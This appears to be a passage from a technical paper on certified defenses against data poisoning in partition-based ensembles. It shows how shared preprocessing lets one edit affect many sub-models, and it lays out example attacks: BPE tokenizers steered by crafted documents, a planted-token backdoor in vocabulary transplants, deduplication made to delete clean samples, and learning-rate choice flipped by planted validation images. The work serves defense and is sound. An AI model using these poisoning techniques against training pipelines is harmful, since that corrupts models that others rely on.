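| 2 | 20, 70 | 10, 60 | 20, 60 |
| 3 | 30, 80 | 20, 70 | 30, 70 |
| 4 | 40, 90 | 30, 80 | 40, 80 |
| 5 | 50, 100 | 40, 90 | 50, 90 |

Inserting 5 at the front moves every other number down one place, which changes all five partitions. Part of this change is only renumbering, because four of the old pairs move intact to the next partition. If every sub-model used the same random seed, four of the five old sub-models would reappear and only one vote would change. But Levine and Feizi use the partition's number as its seed, because varied seeds make the sub-models' errors less alike. The sub-models trained on those four pairs would therefore use new seeds.

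Inserting 55 in the middle breaks up every old pair, so giving the sub-models the same seed would not help. With 50,000 images in 1,000 partitions, one image inserted halfway down the list replaces about 25 of the 50 images in every partition. The attacker can choose the position by setting the image's first few pixels.

Hashing each image, as plain DPA does, avoids this with little loss in performance. Levine and Feizi tried both methods in nine settings of SS-DPA, and the ensemble's accuracy never differed by more than 0.12 percentage points. The median radius was the same in five settings. It fell most on handwritten digits with 3,000 partitions, from 645 label flips to 606.

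They attribute the loss to unequal partitions. When partitions are small, a sub-model loses more accuracy from having ten images too few than it gains from having ten too many. Sorting gives every partition almost exactly the same number of images.

Other common ways of splitting data have the same weakness as sorting. If the first 1,000 rows of a file form one partition and the next 1,000 form another, deleting the first row moves one row across every boundary. Shuffling with a fixed random seed doesn't help, because the shuffled order usually depends on the number of rows. Stratified splitting, which gives each partition the same share of every class, can fail even against label flips. If the defender lists the images of each class separately and deals them out to the partitions in turn, one flipped label moves an image from one list to another, and many of the images further down both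 lists change partition.

### Schedules and weights based on counts

The size of the dataset, n, is also a shared output, and every insertion or deletion changes it by one. Many pipelines use it to decide how long to train. Suppose a defender with 50,000 images and 50 partitions trains in batches of 100, and sets the number of steps in one pass through a partition to n/(50 × 100), rounded up. That gives 10 steps for 50,000 images and 11 for 50,001. Over 100 passes, one inserted image lengthens the training of every sub-model from 1,000 steps to 1,100.

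The learning rate may change at every step as well. Summers and Dinneen, like many others, lower it along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. Without the warm-up, the rate at step t is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{N}\right)$$

where N is the total number of steps. If N depends on the size of the whole dataset, so does the rate at almost every step. The defender can set N in advance, or compute it from the size of each partition.

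The number of partitions, k, can also let one edit affect many sub-models if it is computed from the dataset size. By Wang and Feizi's rule of thumb, a defender with 50,000 images who wants 1,000 per sub-model would use 50 partitions. If the defender rounds the quotient down, deleting one image reduces k to 49, and the hash function reassigns nearly every image. The image whose pixels sum to 101,337 moves from partition 37 to partition 5. Rounding to the nearest whole number keeps k at 50 for any attack of up to 499 edits, far more than 50 sub-models could certify.

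Class weights are more treacherous, because they depend on the labels. To stop a common class from dominating, engineers often multiply the training loss for class c by

$$w_c = \frac{n}{C \, n_c}$$

where C is the number of classes and n_c the number of samples in class c. If 100 of 10,000 scans show a tumour, the weight for tumours is 10,000/(2 × 100), or 50. Flipping one healthy label raises the count to 101 and lowers the weight to 49.5 for every sub-model. The shared encoder in SS-DPA survives this attack unchanged, but adding global class weights would leave its certificates without support even against label flips.

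Weights computed within each partition do not leak information between partitions. However, with 200 scans per partition, about 13% of partitions would contain no tumours, and the formula would divide by zero. Weights fixed in advance, based on how common tumours usually are, avoid both the leak and the division by zero.

### Transforms that use one image at a time

Histogram equalization is a local step, although it can change an image drastically. It uses only the image's own pixels to spread brightness values more evenly over the available range.

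Levine and Feizi tried it on photos of German traffic signs taken in very different light. With 50 partitions, the accuracy of a single sub-model rose from 73.9% to 81.0%, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 89.2% to 91.8%. The median certified radius rose from 20 edits to 23, close to the maximum of 25. These radii are as well supported as those of plain DPA.

The improvement was larger with 100 partitions. The paper's explanation is that a small partition may contain no dark examples of a particular sign, and equalization makes the missing lighting conditions matter less to the sub-model trained on it.

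Similar preprocessing steps can differ in whether they let one image affect every partition. Levine and Feizi resize the traffic-sign images, which range from 15 to 250 pixels across, to 48 by 48. This step is local because the target size is fixed. Padding every image to the size of the largest one in the dataset would be shared, and one huge inserted image would change every partition. Subtracting an image's own mean brightness is also local, while subtracting the average image of the whole training set is shared. Normalizing each image by its own mean and standard deviation removes the need for the six shared constants, but it also discards the overall brightness, which may help distinguish some classes.

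## Tokenizers fitted to the whole corpus

A language model can use text only after a program called a tokenizer has split it into tokens. Engineers usually fit the tokenizer's vocabulary to a large sample of the training text. If they fit it to the whole corpus before partitioning, every sub-model's input depends on the text in all the other partitions.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

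Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, describe the procedure:

1. Split the text into words, usually at spaces. Later merges cannot join two words.
2. Split each word into bytes. An English letter is one byte, and the possible bytes form the starting vocabulary.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens and merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs.
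4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

The result is an ordered list of merges. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the merges in that order.

Suppose the partitions together contain "abc" ten times and "ab" once, and the vocabulary has room for one merge. The pair a–b occurs 11 times and b–c 10 times, so BPE merges a and b, and "abc" becomes ab + c. If an attacker inserts one document that contains "bc" twice, b–c occurs 12 times and BPE merges b and c instead. "abc" then becomes a + bc in every partition where it occurs, so this one document can affect all k sub-models.

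If there were room for a second merge, both versions would learn "abc" as a single token, and only "ab" and "bc" on their own would still be split differently. But even text that is split as before can cause a leak, because its tokens may be numbered differently. Tokenizers number tokens in the order they are merged, and a model looks up a token's starting weights by its number. A new merge early in the list shifts all the later numbers, so those tokens start training from different weights even with the same random seed. Summers and Dinneen found with image networks that even a tiny change to the starting weights can alter many predictions.

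In a real corpus, the most frequent pair may lead by thousands of occurrences, but a single document can contain "bc" a million times and still count as one edit. Unlike pixel values, pair counts have no upper limit unless the defender sets one.

### Single documents in real vocabularies

Single documents have added tokens to a vocabulary even without an attack. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched language models for under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely occur in the model's training text. They could trace some of these to their sources in StarCoder2, a family of programming models, because its tokenizer data is public. Several long tokens came from a single Java document that repeated a variable name made of misspelled placeholder Latin. Others came from one file of encoded binary data, and some Swiss German words came from one list of solutions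 to a word game.

In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) fitted a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens to about 36,000 source-code files. Names from a single PHP project appeared within the first 5,000 merges. They also trained a 100-million-parameter model. When prompted to repeat the 646 tokens that looked most under-trained, the model gave 640 of them a probability below 1%. The vocabulary therefore affected the trained model, but this test does not show how much it affects ordinary answers.

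Under-trained tokens could cause more trouble in a partition ensemble. A token that exists because of one document may occur in only one partition, leaving the other sub-models untrained on it. An attacker could insert a document that repeats a rare product name until the name becomes a token. When a customer later asks about the product, nearly all the sub-models would receive an untrained token instead of several familiar ones. Land and Bartolo note that such tokens can lead to invented or garbled output.

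Merge lists also depend on the overall make-up of a corpus. Each merge shows which pair was most frequent at that point, and Hayase and colleagues used thousands of these comparisons to infer the contents of a tokenizer's training text. For mixtures of ten languages, their estimates of each language's share were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guesses. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not English.

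Individual websites also leave traces in a tokenizer. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers with and without a given site and looked for tokens that appeared mainly when the site was included. OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) improved on the method. Given one site from the training text and one from outside it, their test ranks the training site higher 75% of the time for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 87.5% of the time for 200,000, compared with 50% for guessing.

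They explain this with a simplified model in which a string becomes a token if its frequency in the corpus reaches a threshold θ. Adding a dataset D to the other text C then creates the token t if

$$\operatorname{freq}_{C}(t) < \theta \le \operatorname{freq}_{C}(t) + \operatorname{freq}_D(t)$$

A larger vocabulary has a lower threshold, so a site can raise more of its rare strings above it. An attacker who writes D can satisfy the condition for almost any string.

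Each site in these tests contributed up to about 1,200 samples, so including one site counts as many edits, and the text was ordinary web content. None of these studies trained a partition ensemble, and there seems to be no published attack on such an ensemble through its tokenizer. The StarCoder2 cases show that one document can change the shared output, so the certificates are unsupported, though it is unknown whether any of them would be false.

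### Tokenizers that the attacker cannot change

The easiest fix is to use a tokenizer from before the attack and never refit it. The ensembles of Ghitu and Wicker already do this, because their sub-models start from public models and keep those models' tokenizers. If a defender adds tokens for words that are frequent in the new corpus, poisoned documents can again affect every sub-model through the shared tokenizer.

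An old tokenizer may suit the new text poorly. The open language models GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer fitted to GPT-NeoX's training text. Land and Bartolo tested 993 suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed 10 as under-trained in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. A poor fit may lower accuracy, but it does not affect the proof.

The defender also has to trust whoever supplied the tokenizer. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an attack on developers who transplant vocabulary from a donor model into another model. The attacker adds one token to the donor's vocabulary, and the donor still passes its usual checks. After the transplant, one model answered a harmless prompt by repeating the planted token 256 times. If every sub-model used such a vocabulary, they would all fail together, as they would if they shared a poisoned base model.

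Privacy researchers have accepted a similar limit. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model that was trained with differential privacy but uses the same non-private tokenizer as earlier Gemma models. Its privacy guarantee covers the training of the weights, but not the text used to build the vocabulary.

A defender can also skip merges and give the sub-models raw bytes. The 256 possible byte values are the same for every corpus, so poisoned text cannot change them. However, the same text is about 3.6 times as long in bytes as in tokens from the tokenizers that Chizhov and colleagues tested. The extra length is probably acceptable for a classifier of short messages, but in Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling test, voting on every byte could raise the time per answer from 150 seconds to about nine minutes.

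### Capping each document's counts

For a defender who wants a vocabulary fitted to the new corpus, Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count. This cap makes it possible to check whether an attack could change the merges, though it provides no guarantee by itself.

Let C be the cap, m_t the pair that BPE merges at step t, and n_t(p) the capped count of a pair p at that step. No attack of r edits can change the merge list if

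$$n_t(m_t) - n_t(p) > rC \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every other pair } p$$

The proof goes through the list one merge at a time. If the earlier merges are the same, every untouched document is split as before and contributes the same counts. An inserted document can add at most C to the count of another pair, and a deleted one can remove at most C from the count of the most frequent pair. So r edits reduce the lead by at most rC, and the same pair is still merged. As with the median brightness, the certified radius is the smaller of r and the radius from the vote.

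Suppose each word in the example is in its own document and the cap is 1. An inserted document with a million copies of "bc" now only produces a tie at 11, and the attacker needs a second such document to put b–c ahead.

The differential privacy version of this problem is harder. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) explains that adding noise to the counts requires a limit on each person's total contribution, while a tokenizer needs counts for an exponentially large set of sequences. The check above needs only a limit for each pair, because it compares two pairs at a time.

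Long merge lists will almost certainly fail this test. Suppose the capped counts fall from 1,000 to 100 over the last 10,000 merges. That range contains only 901 whole numbers, so many of these merges must be tied or nearly tied with a rival. Reordering two merges often does little harm, because merges that never compete for the same letters split the text the same way in either order. But the vocabulary has a limited size, and one edit can decide which of several tied pairs gets the last place. Training sub-models for every reachable tokenizer is impractical, since 20 independent ties already allow more than a million vocabularies.

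A cap of 1 leaves the most common pairs almost tied, because nearly every long English document contains both "th" and "he". A higher cap separates these pairs but gives each edit more influence.

Jain and colleagues tested a cap of 1 per website. With 12,000 tokens, their test for included sites scored 52.3%, little better than guessing, and the tokens were 1.2% shorter on average. With 200,000 tokens, the test scored 72.5%. Removing rare tokens after training lowered that score to about 59%, but this meant deleting about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens. Even a score of exactly 50% would not support a certificate, because the sites were not trying to change the vocabulary.

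Chizhov and colleagues limit the influence of single sources differently. Their best version ranks a pair by

$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L$$

where F is its frequency, R the number of repositories that contain it and L the number of programming languages. A pair from one repository scores zero, since log 1 = 0. This reduced the number of confirmed under-trained tokens from 640 to 44 and slightly improved compression. It is useful against accidents, but one document can still raise F without limit for any pair that already occurs in two repositories.

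The check is most likely to succeed when the tokenizer has a few hundred merges. The defender has to choose that number in advance, just as they have to choose the number of decimals in advance when rounding normalization constants.

### One tokenizer per partition

If each partition has its own tokenizer, an edit to one partition changes only that partition's tokenizer and sub-model. This works well for classification because the sub-models can split the input differently and still choose from the same classes. However, each tokenizer has less text to learn from, and a pretrained base model is hard to use because its weights were trained with a different vocabulary.

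In generation, the sub-models vote on the next token, so different vocabularies can split the vote even when the sub-models agree on the text. Suppose 50 sub-models are all about to write "bread". If the first token is "bread" in 20 vocabularies, "bre" in 16 and "b" in 14, the radius is at most 2. With a common vocabulary, the vote would be unanimous and the radius at least 24.

The next step is awkward too, because every sub-model has to continue from the winning token even if its own tokenizer would never have put a token boundary there. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OLMo2-1B, which was trained with " world" always encoded as a single token. The model gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", but gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello".

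Their method, ByteSampler, lets such models work with bytes without retraining. It considers all valid token sequences that match the text so far, groups them by next byte, and sums the probabilities in each group. Each sub-model can then vote for its most probable next byte, and all 50 would vote for "b", then "r", and so on. The conversion uses only the sub-model and its own tokenizer, so it does not leak. On average it processes 0.72 more tokens than ordinary generation, but this overhead recurs for every byte.

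*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) suggests a faster alternative, voting over the largest set of tokens that all the vocabularies share. In a partition ensemble, this would reintroduce the leak because the shared set depends on every partition. One edit that removes a token from one vocabulary removes it from the set for every model.

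Other ways of combining language models may not use a vote. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also converts models to bytes, then combines the probabilities they give to whole strings. Multiplying the probabilities worked better than averaging them. But multiplication is dangerous in a defense against poisoning, because a single corrupted sub-model can rule out any answer by giving it a probability of zero.

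Ghitu and Wicker also let each sub-model write a whole phrase on its own before the vote. A defender could compare these phrases as text, so the sub-models would not need a common vocabulary. However, slight differences in wording split the vote, especially when the phrases are long. Voting on whole phrases suits answers from a fixed list, such as tool names, where generation amounts to classification.

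### Word lists and document frequencies

Simpler text classifiers often use a list of the most frequent words in place of a tokenizer. One document that repeats a rare word often enough can add that word to the list and push another off, which changes the input to every sub-model.

Many of these classifiers also give each word the weight log(N/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. A document can add only 1 to d, however often it repeats the word, but inserting a document changes N and therefore almost every weight. If a word appears in 9 of 10,000 documents, inserting another that contains it lowers its weight from 7.01 to 6.91 in all partitions. The defender can avoid both leaks by computing the list and the weights separately for each partition.

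## Deduplication and filtering across partitions

Deduplication and quality filters determine which samples a sub-model receives, while tokenizers and normalization constants change how those samples are represented. Engineers usually run deduplication and filtering on the whole dataset before splitting it, so one inserted sample can make the pipeline delete clean samples from other partitions.

### Exact copies stay together

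In DPA, a sample's content determines its partition, so exact copies always land in the same one. Removing them affects only that partition, whether the defender keeps one copy or deletes them all. An attacker who inserts a copy of a clean image may cause the defender to delete the original, but this can change only that partition's vote.

This works only if the hash function and the duplicate check use the same version of the sample. Wang and colleagues define their hash function on an image together with its label, so copies of an image with different labels can end up in different partitions. A duplicate check that ignores labels would then compare samples across partitions. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by hashing only the pixels, but they hash traffic-sign photographs at their original size and resize them afterwards. Two different originals can become identical at 48 by 48 pixels,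 so a defender who removes copies after resizing must do so separately in each partition.

Web pages raise the same issue. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes exact deduplication on the text extracted from each page, which reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents. For a partition ensemble to do this separately within each partition, the hash function that assigns pages to partitions would also have to use the extracted text, since pages with different code can contain the same text.

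### How pipelines find near-duplicates

Most pipelines also remove near-duplicates, such as two web pages that differ only in their footers. Near-duplicates have different hash values, so with 50 partitions, two of them fall into different partitions 98% of the time.

The usual method for text is MinHash. It treats a text as the set of its runs of, say, five consecutive words. The similarity s of two texts is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in either. To estimate s with little computation, the program applies a hash function to every run in a text and keeps the smallest value. Two texts have the same smallest value with probability s.

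Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, compute 14 blocks of eight such values for each text, using different hash functions. Two texts match if they agree on at least one whole block, which has a probability of

$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

This probability is about 92% for a similarity of 0.8 and 5% for a similarity of 0.5. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a collection of Portuguese web text, describes the remaining steps. The program lists the matching pairs, joins them into groups, and keeps one text from each group. A group can contain two texts that don't resemble each other if a chain of matches connects them.

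### One insertion that changes 41 partitions

Suppose 50 sub-models sort emails into genuine and spam, and the training data includes forty genuine notices from one bank. All forty contain the same standard text, which has 500 runs of words, and each adds 100 runs of its own. Any two notices therefore share 500 of the 700 different runs they contain between them, a similarity of 71%. The pipeline treats emails as duplicates only if they are at least 80% similar, so it keeps all forty.

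The attacker inserts an email that contains only the standard text copied from one notice. This email shares 500 of 600 runs with every notice, a similarity of 83%, so it joins all forty notices into one connected group. The pipeline keeps only one email from the group. If it keeps the attacker's, it deletes all forty clean notices.

If the vote on a new notice from the bank is 35 to 15 for "genuine", the ensemble can withstand ten changed votes. In the worst case, the forty notices are in forty different partitions and the inserted email is in another, so one edit changes 41 partitions. With a reach of 41, the certified radius falls from 10 to 0. A random hash function would spread the notices over about 28 partitions on average, which is still far more than ten.

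The radius of 10 is now unsupported, but it may still be correct, depending on how much those forty emails affected the sub-models. Losing one notice would hardly change a sub-model trained on hundreds of other bank notices. But if each notice was the only one of its kind in its partition, many sub-models might start to classify the bank's emails as spam.

### How the rule affects the reach

The result also depends on which samples the pipeline keeps. The table applies several rules to the bank's forty notices and the inserted email.

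| Rule | What remains | Partitions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest in each group | The inserted email | 41 |
| Keep the longest in each group | One notice | 39 |
| Keep the first seen, inserted email read first | The inserted email | 41 |
| Keep the first seen, inserted email read last | All forty notices | 0 |
| Drop all copies | Nothing | 40 |

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes keeping the page with the most recent crawl date, which favours an attacker who publishes last. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a corpus of old Polish texts, describes keeping the longest document. That rule would keep one of the forty bank notices, because any email similar enough to all of them must be shorter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes choosing at random. If one random number generator makes all the choices in sequence, an extra group can change every later choice,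 even in groups unrelated to the inserted sample.

A first-seen rule reads the samples in order and drops any that resembles an earlier one. A single inserted sample can change the rule's decisions on many clean samples, even if it resembles only one of them. Suppose forty samples form a chain in which each resembles only its neighbours. If the rule compares new samples only with those it has kept, it keeps the first, drops the second, keeps the third, and so on. If an attacker inserts a sample at the front that resembles the first, the rule drops the first, keeps the second, and drops the third, reversing its decision on all forty.

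Comparing each sample with every earlier one, including those already dropped, stops this chain reaction. If the defender also processes samples in order of collection date, and those dates are trustworthy, a sample inserted after all the clean data cannot remove any of it, so its reach is 1. Deleting an old sample can still bring back every later sample that was dropped for resembling it.

Dropping all copies of a duplicated sample lets an attacker delete a clean sample by inserting a copy of it, and leaves no trace because the inserted copy is dropped too. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes such a rule for repeated passages. MinHash keeps one copy of each duplicated document, and a second step cuts every copy of any passage that still occurs more than once.

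An attack that exploits passage removal doesn't require any special pattern in the clean data. An attacker can insert one document that quotes a different passage from each of forty clean documents, causing the pipeline to cut those passages from all forty. Olmo 3's pipeline looks for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, so 20,000 bytes of quotations would be enough to create forty matches. It keeps at least one occurrence of each string, but this protects a clean document only if the pipeline keeps the copy in that document.

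### Evidence from attacks on privacy

The closest experiment comes from privacy research. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, used deduplication to find out whether a particular image was in a training set. They inserted near-copies of the image with a wrong label. If the image was present, deduplication removed most of the near-copies, so the model learned the wrong label only when the image was absent and the near-copies stayed.

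For this to work, the near-copies must resemble the target image but not each other. The pipeline compared images by the cosine similarity of their features, with 0.9 as the threshold. Debenedetti and colleagues constructed images whose features had a similarity of 0.9 to the target's but only 0.81 to one another's. In the email example, the attacker instead inserts the email that resembles each of the clean notices, which are less similar to one another.

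The tests used CIFAR-10 and the default settings of a popular deduplication program. With eight near-copies and a keep-one rule, the attack identified 96.0% of the images that were in the training set, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Without deduplication, the best earlier attack with eight planted images identified 30.5%. With a single exact copy, the attack identified 99.6% under a drop-all rule but 45.6% under a keep-one rule, because the planted copy survived about half the time. The attack tolerated errors of about 2% in the attacker's guess of the threshold, so slightly randomizing the threshold would not stop it.

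In a second test, Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image, deduplicated the data, and trained models with differential privacy. Removing that one image from the original data changed 256 samples in the deduplicated data. The attack showed that the true ε for the whole pipeline was at least 7.5 when the calculated value was 1, and at least 22 when it was 3. An ε of 1 limits the change in probabilities to a factor of about 2.7, while an ε of 7.5 allows a factor of about 1,800.

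The private algorithm met its proven guarantee, but that guarantee applied to the deduplicated data. A partition ensemble has the same problem. A radius of 10 computed after deduplication correctly covers ten edits to the remaining samples, but the attacker edits the original collection, and one insertion there may cause 41 edits to the deduplicated data. If a hash function spread 256 changed samples over 50 partitions, every partition would usually receive at least one.

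A poisoning attacker could not directly reuse the method from this experiment, though. Debenedetti and colleagues planted the 256 near-copies themselves, which would count as 256 edits, while an ensemble of 50 sub-models can certify at most 25. A poisoning attacker has to find suitable clean samples already in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues also measured what a single model had learned about the planted images, so their results do not show how many votes would change in an ensemble. There seems to be no published attack on a partition ensemble through deduplication.

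### How large datasets are deduplicated now

Developers of large language datasets combine several kinds of duplicate removal. For Olmo 3, exact matching reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion, and MinHash then reduced those to 9.8 billion. Removing repeated passages cut 14% of the remaining text. For Beam, near-duplicate removal reduced the general English web text from 101 trillion tokens to 47 trillion. An ensemble trained on such data has no supported certificate against an attacker who could publish pages before the crawl, unless the defender can bound how far the effects of those pages spread through these steps.

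Some pipelines also use the number of copies as a sign of quality. *K2-V2* (2025) describes training three times on a document with two to five copies, and up to ten times on one with more than 1,000. An attacker who publishes one near-copy of a unique page can therefore triple that page's weight in another partition, even if the pipeline discards the near-copy. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) treats a text as better if several source datasets contain it. An attacker could fake this sign of quality by placing near-copies of a text in two of those datasets.

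In FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues calculate what share of texts their quality filters remove at each group size, and give the highest weight to the size with the lowest share. One inserted text can slightly change these shares, and so change the weight of every text with the same group size. Rounding the weights might keep them constant, as it did for the normalization constants, but the defender would have to check.

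### Filters with a moving cut-off

A quality filter that applies a fixed rule to each sample is a local step. For example, the multilingual dataset mC4 keeps a document if a language detector's confidence is at least 70%. Removing documents that overlap with a fixed list of test questions is also local. A filter becomes a shared step when its cut-off depends on the other samples.

Some percentile rules have a small reach. If a filter removes the lowest-scoring 10% of texts, rounded down, and breaks ties by content, one insertion can move at most one clean text across the boundary and may also add the inserted text. The reach is therefore 2 for every training set, and the radius of 10 in the example falls to 5. This requires the scores to be local, which they are not if the defender trained the scoring model on the same data.

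Ties can make the reach much larger. If 500 texts have the same score and the filter treats them alike, moving the cut-off past that score changes all 500. The reach can also grow with the number of boundaries. Olmo 3's pipeline divides each topic into 20 quality tiers by rank and uses the tiers to decide how often to repeat a text. One insertion can shift a text across each of the 19 boundaries between tiers, so it can change up to 20 partitions.

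Beam's pipeline divides documents into 20 tiers with equal numbers of tokens, rather than documents, and keeps the top nine. If an attacker inserts a million-token document with a top score, the kept tiers grow by only 450,000 tokens, so about 550 other documents of 1,000 tokens each fall below the cut-off. Limiting document length before ranking would reduce this effect.

Other filters use averages or standard deviations. For each language, FineWeb2's language filter sets its threshold to the median confidence score of the texts minus one standard deviation, clipped to the range 0.3 to 0.9. If the median is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the difference is 0.95, so the threshold is 0.9, and a small attack on a large dataset leaves it unchanged. If the difference is between 0.3 and 0.9, however, almost any edit can move the threshold slightly.

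The defender can still certify some predictions when the threshold moves. First, the defender calculates an interval that contains every threshold an attack of r edits could produce. Let q_r be the number of existing texts with scores in that interval. Only those texts and the edited ones can change the partitions, so the prediction is safe as long as

$$q_r + r \le \rho(x)$$

With a vote radius of 10 and three texts in the interval for seven edits, the defender can certify seven edits.

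Poison-detection filters can cause the same problem as quality filters. Activation clustering groups samples by their features in a model trained on the whole dataset, then removes groups below a minimum size. If the minimum is 11, deleting one sample from a group of 11 makes the filter remove the other ten.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) ranks image-text pairs against the rest of the dataset and chooses how many to remove based on the data. Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. But it also removed 5% to 20% of the pairs in datasets that contained no poison. Inserting one pair could change which other pairs the filter removes, altering many partitions at once. A defender who runs it before partitioning may therefore stop more known attacks but lose the proof against unknown ones. Running it separately in each partition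 would preserve the proof, but the filter would have less data for its comparisons.

### Removing duplicates inside each partition

The simplest fix is to split the data first and remove near-duplicates separately in each partition. DPA's original theorem then applies, but near-duplicates in different partitions remain. With 50 partitions, a group of five near-duplicates shrinks to an average of 4.8. A group of 1,000 shrinks to about 50, roughly one per partition.

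*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English language models, describes deduplicating a French web dataset in two passes. Removing near-duplicates within each of ten parts reduced the dataset from 3.5 trillion tokens to 2 trillion, and a second pass over all the parts together reduced it to 822 billion. The first pass accounted for 56% of the tokens removed, and this share would probably be lower with more partitions.

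The remaining copies may do little harm. For FineWeb, removing near-duplicates across all 96 web crawls improved models only modestly. In one old crawl, the pages the pipeline kept were worse for training than those it removed. FineWeb2 does benefit from global removal in most of the languages tested, so the harm depends on the data. Each sub-model trains on at most one copy of a page, but copies in different partitions can lead sub-models to make the same mistakes.

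### Putting similar samples in the same partition

Deduplication could run separately within each partition if near-duplicates always fell into the same one. No hash function can guarantee this and still produce more than one partition, because a series of small changes can turn any text into any other, with each step producing a near-duplicate of the previous text. Every possible text would therefore have to be in the same partition.

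A defender can keep most near-duplicates together by using a single MinHash value to choose each text's partition. Two texts with 80% similarity then share a partition about 80% of the time, compared with 2% for an ordinary hash function. The value depends only on the text itself, so the theorem still applies if the defender compares texts only within partitions. Sorting the texts into connected groups first and assigning each group as a whole would not be safe, because one text that connects many groups, like the bank email that joined forty, could change the partition of all of them.

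Keeping similar texts together makes the partitions less alike. On average, about 33 of the forty bank notices would share a smallest value from their standard text and land in one partition. Most of the other sub-models would then have no notices from that bank in their training data. The method suits data in which near-duplicates add little information, but it can reduce the lead on inputs that resemble a common template. It can also produce very unequal partitions if one common phrase determines the smallest value for many texts.

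### Bounding how much one insertion can remove

A defender who wants to compare texts across partitions needs a limit on how many clean samples one insertion can remove. An observed maximum is not enough, because the attacker can write a text that resembles more samples than any existing text does. However, the similarities between the clean texts can provide a limit. If an inserted text x has a similarity J of at least 80% to both a and b, then

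$$1 - J(a,b) \le (1 - J(a,x)) + (1 - J(x,b)) \le 0.4$$

so a and b must be at least 60% similar to each other. Suppose no text in the dataset has more than two others at that level. One insertion can then resemble at most three existing texts. Under a drop-all rule, it can remove those three and might also affect its own partition, which gives a reach of 4. The radius of 10 falls to 2. The same limit covers deletions, and it adds up over several edits because each edit affects only its own near-duplicates in the original data. The check requires actual similarities, since MinHash matches can miss some pairs and include others below the threshold.

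Web pages often share long templates, so many would have hundreds of neighbours at 60% and the limit would be useless. A carefully chosen archive is more promising. In the Polish corpus, deduplication removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. But partial overlap was more common, as about 6% of the documents in a later sample were at least half contained in the training data.

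## Hyperparameters chosen on the full dataset

A hyperparameter is a setting that the defender fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps or the number of partitions. Engineers usually choose it by training a model with each candidate value and keeping the value whose model gets the most held-out validation samples right. If an attacker can alter the data used for this choice, the chosen value is a shared output, because every sub-model trains with it.

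A hyperparameter chosen from a short list is less sensitive to edits to the dataset than a mean or an encoder, since most edits leave the choice unchanged. But when two candidates score almost equally, a small edit can change which one is selected.

### A close contest between two learning rates

Suppose a defender sets aside 5,000 of the collected images for validation and splits the rest into 50 partitions. The defender trains one ensemble with a learning rate of 0.1 and another with 0.01. The first classifies 3,500 validation images correctly and the second 3,498, so the defender chooses 0.1. If an attacker adds three images to the validation set that only the second ensemble classifies correctly, its score rises to 3,501 and the defender chooses 0.01 instead, which changes all 50 sub-models. An attacker who knows the pipeline can train both ensembles in advance and look for such images.

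On a given test input, an ensemble might vote 35 to 15 for class A at a rate of 0.1, but 28 to 22 for class B at 0.01. The formula gives the original prediction a radius of 10, yet three edits have changed it to B by switching the rate. The certificate was therefore false, even though no partition changed.

Other hyperparameters can leak in the same way. Many engineers stop training when the validation error stops falling, so a few planted validation images can lengthen or shorten the training of every sub-model. Engineers can also use trials on the data to choose an augmentation policy, which sets the random flips, rotations and colour changes applied to training images. Changing the number of partitions, k, is the most disruptive because it moves nearly every sample to a different partition.

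### Trusted validation data

A validation set is trusted if the attacker cannot alter it, for example because the defender's own staff took and labeled the photographs. Using a trusted set rules out the three-image attack. But the ensembles in the trial are still trained on partitions that the attacker can edit, and those edits can change which learning rate scores best.

Cross-validation offers even less protection. It splits one dataset into parts and uses each in turn for validation, so both sides of every split contain poisoned samples, as *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) points out.

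The chosen value is a true constant if the attacker cannot change the training or validation data used in the trials. DPA's theorem also applies when only the validation set is trusted, provided each sub-model's value is chosen using only that set and the sub-model's own partition, because the validation set is then a constant inside the learning procedure.

If all the sub-models must share one setting, the defender can sometimes use the certificates themselves to prove that the choice is stable. At a fixed learning rate, each ensemble is plain DPA, so its vote on each trusted validation image has a radius. No attack of r edits can make a rival rate s overtake the chosen rate s\* if

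$$R_{s^*}(r) > V - W_s(r)$$

Here V is the number of validation images. R is the number that the chosen ensemble classifies correctly with a radius of at least r, and so will still classify correctly after the attack. W is the number that the rival ensemble misclassifies with a radius of at least r, and so will still misclassify after the attack.

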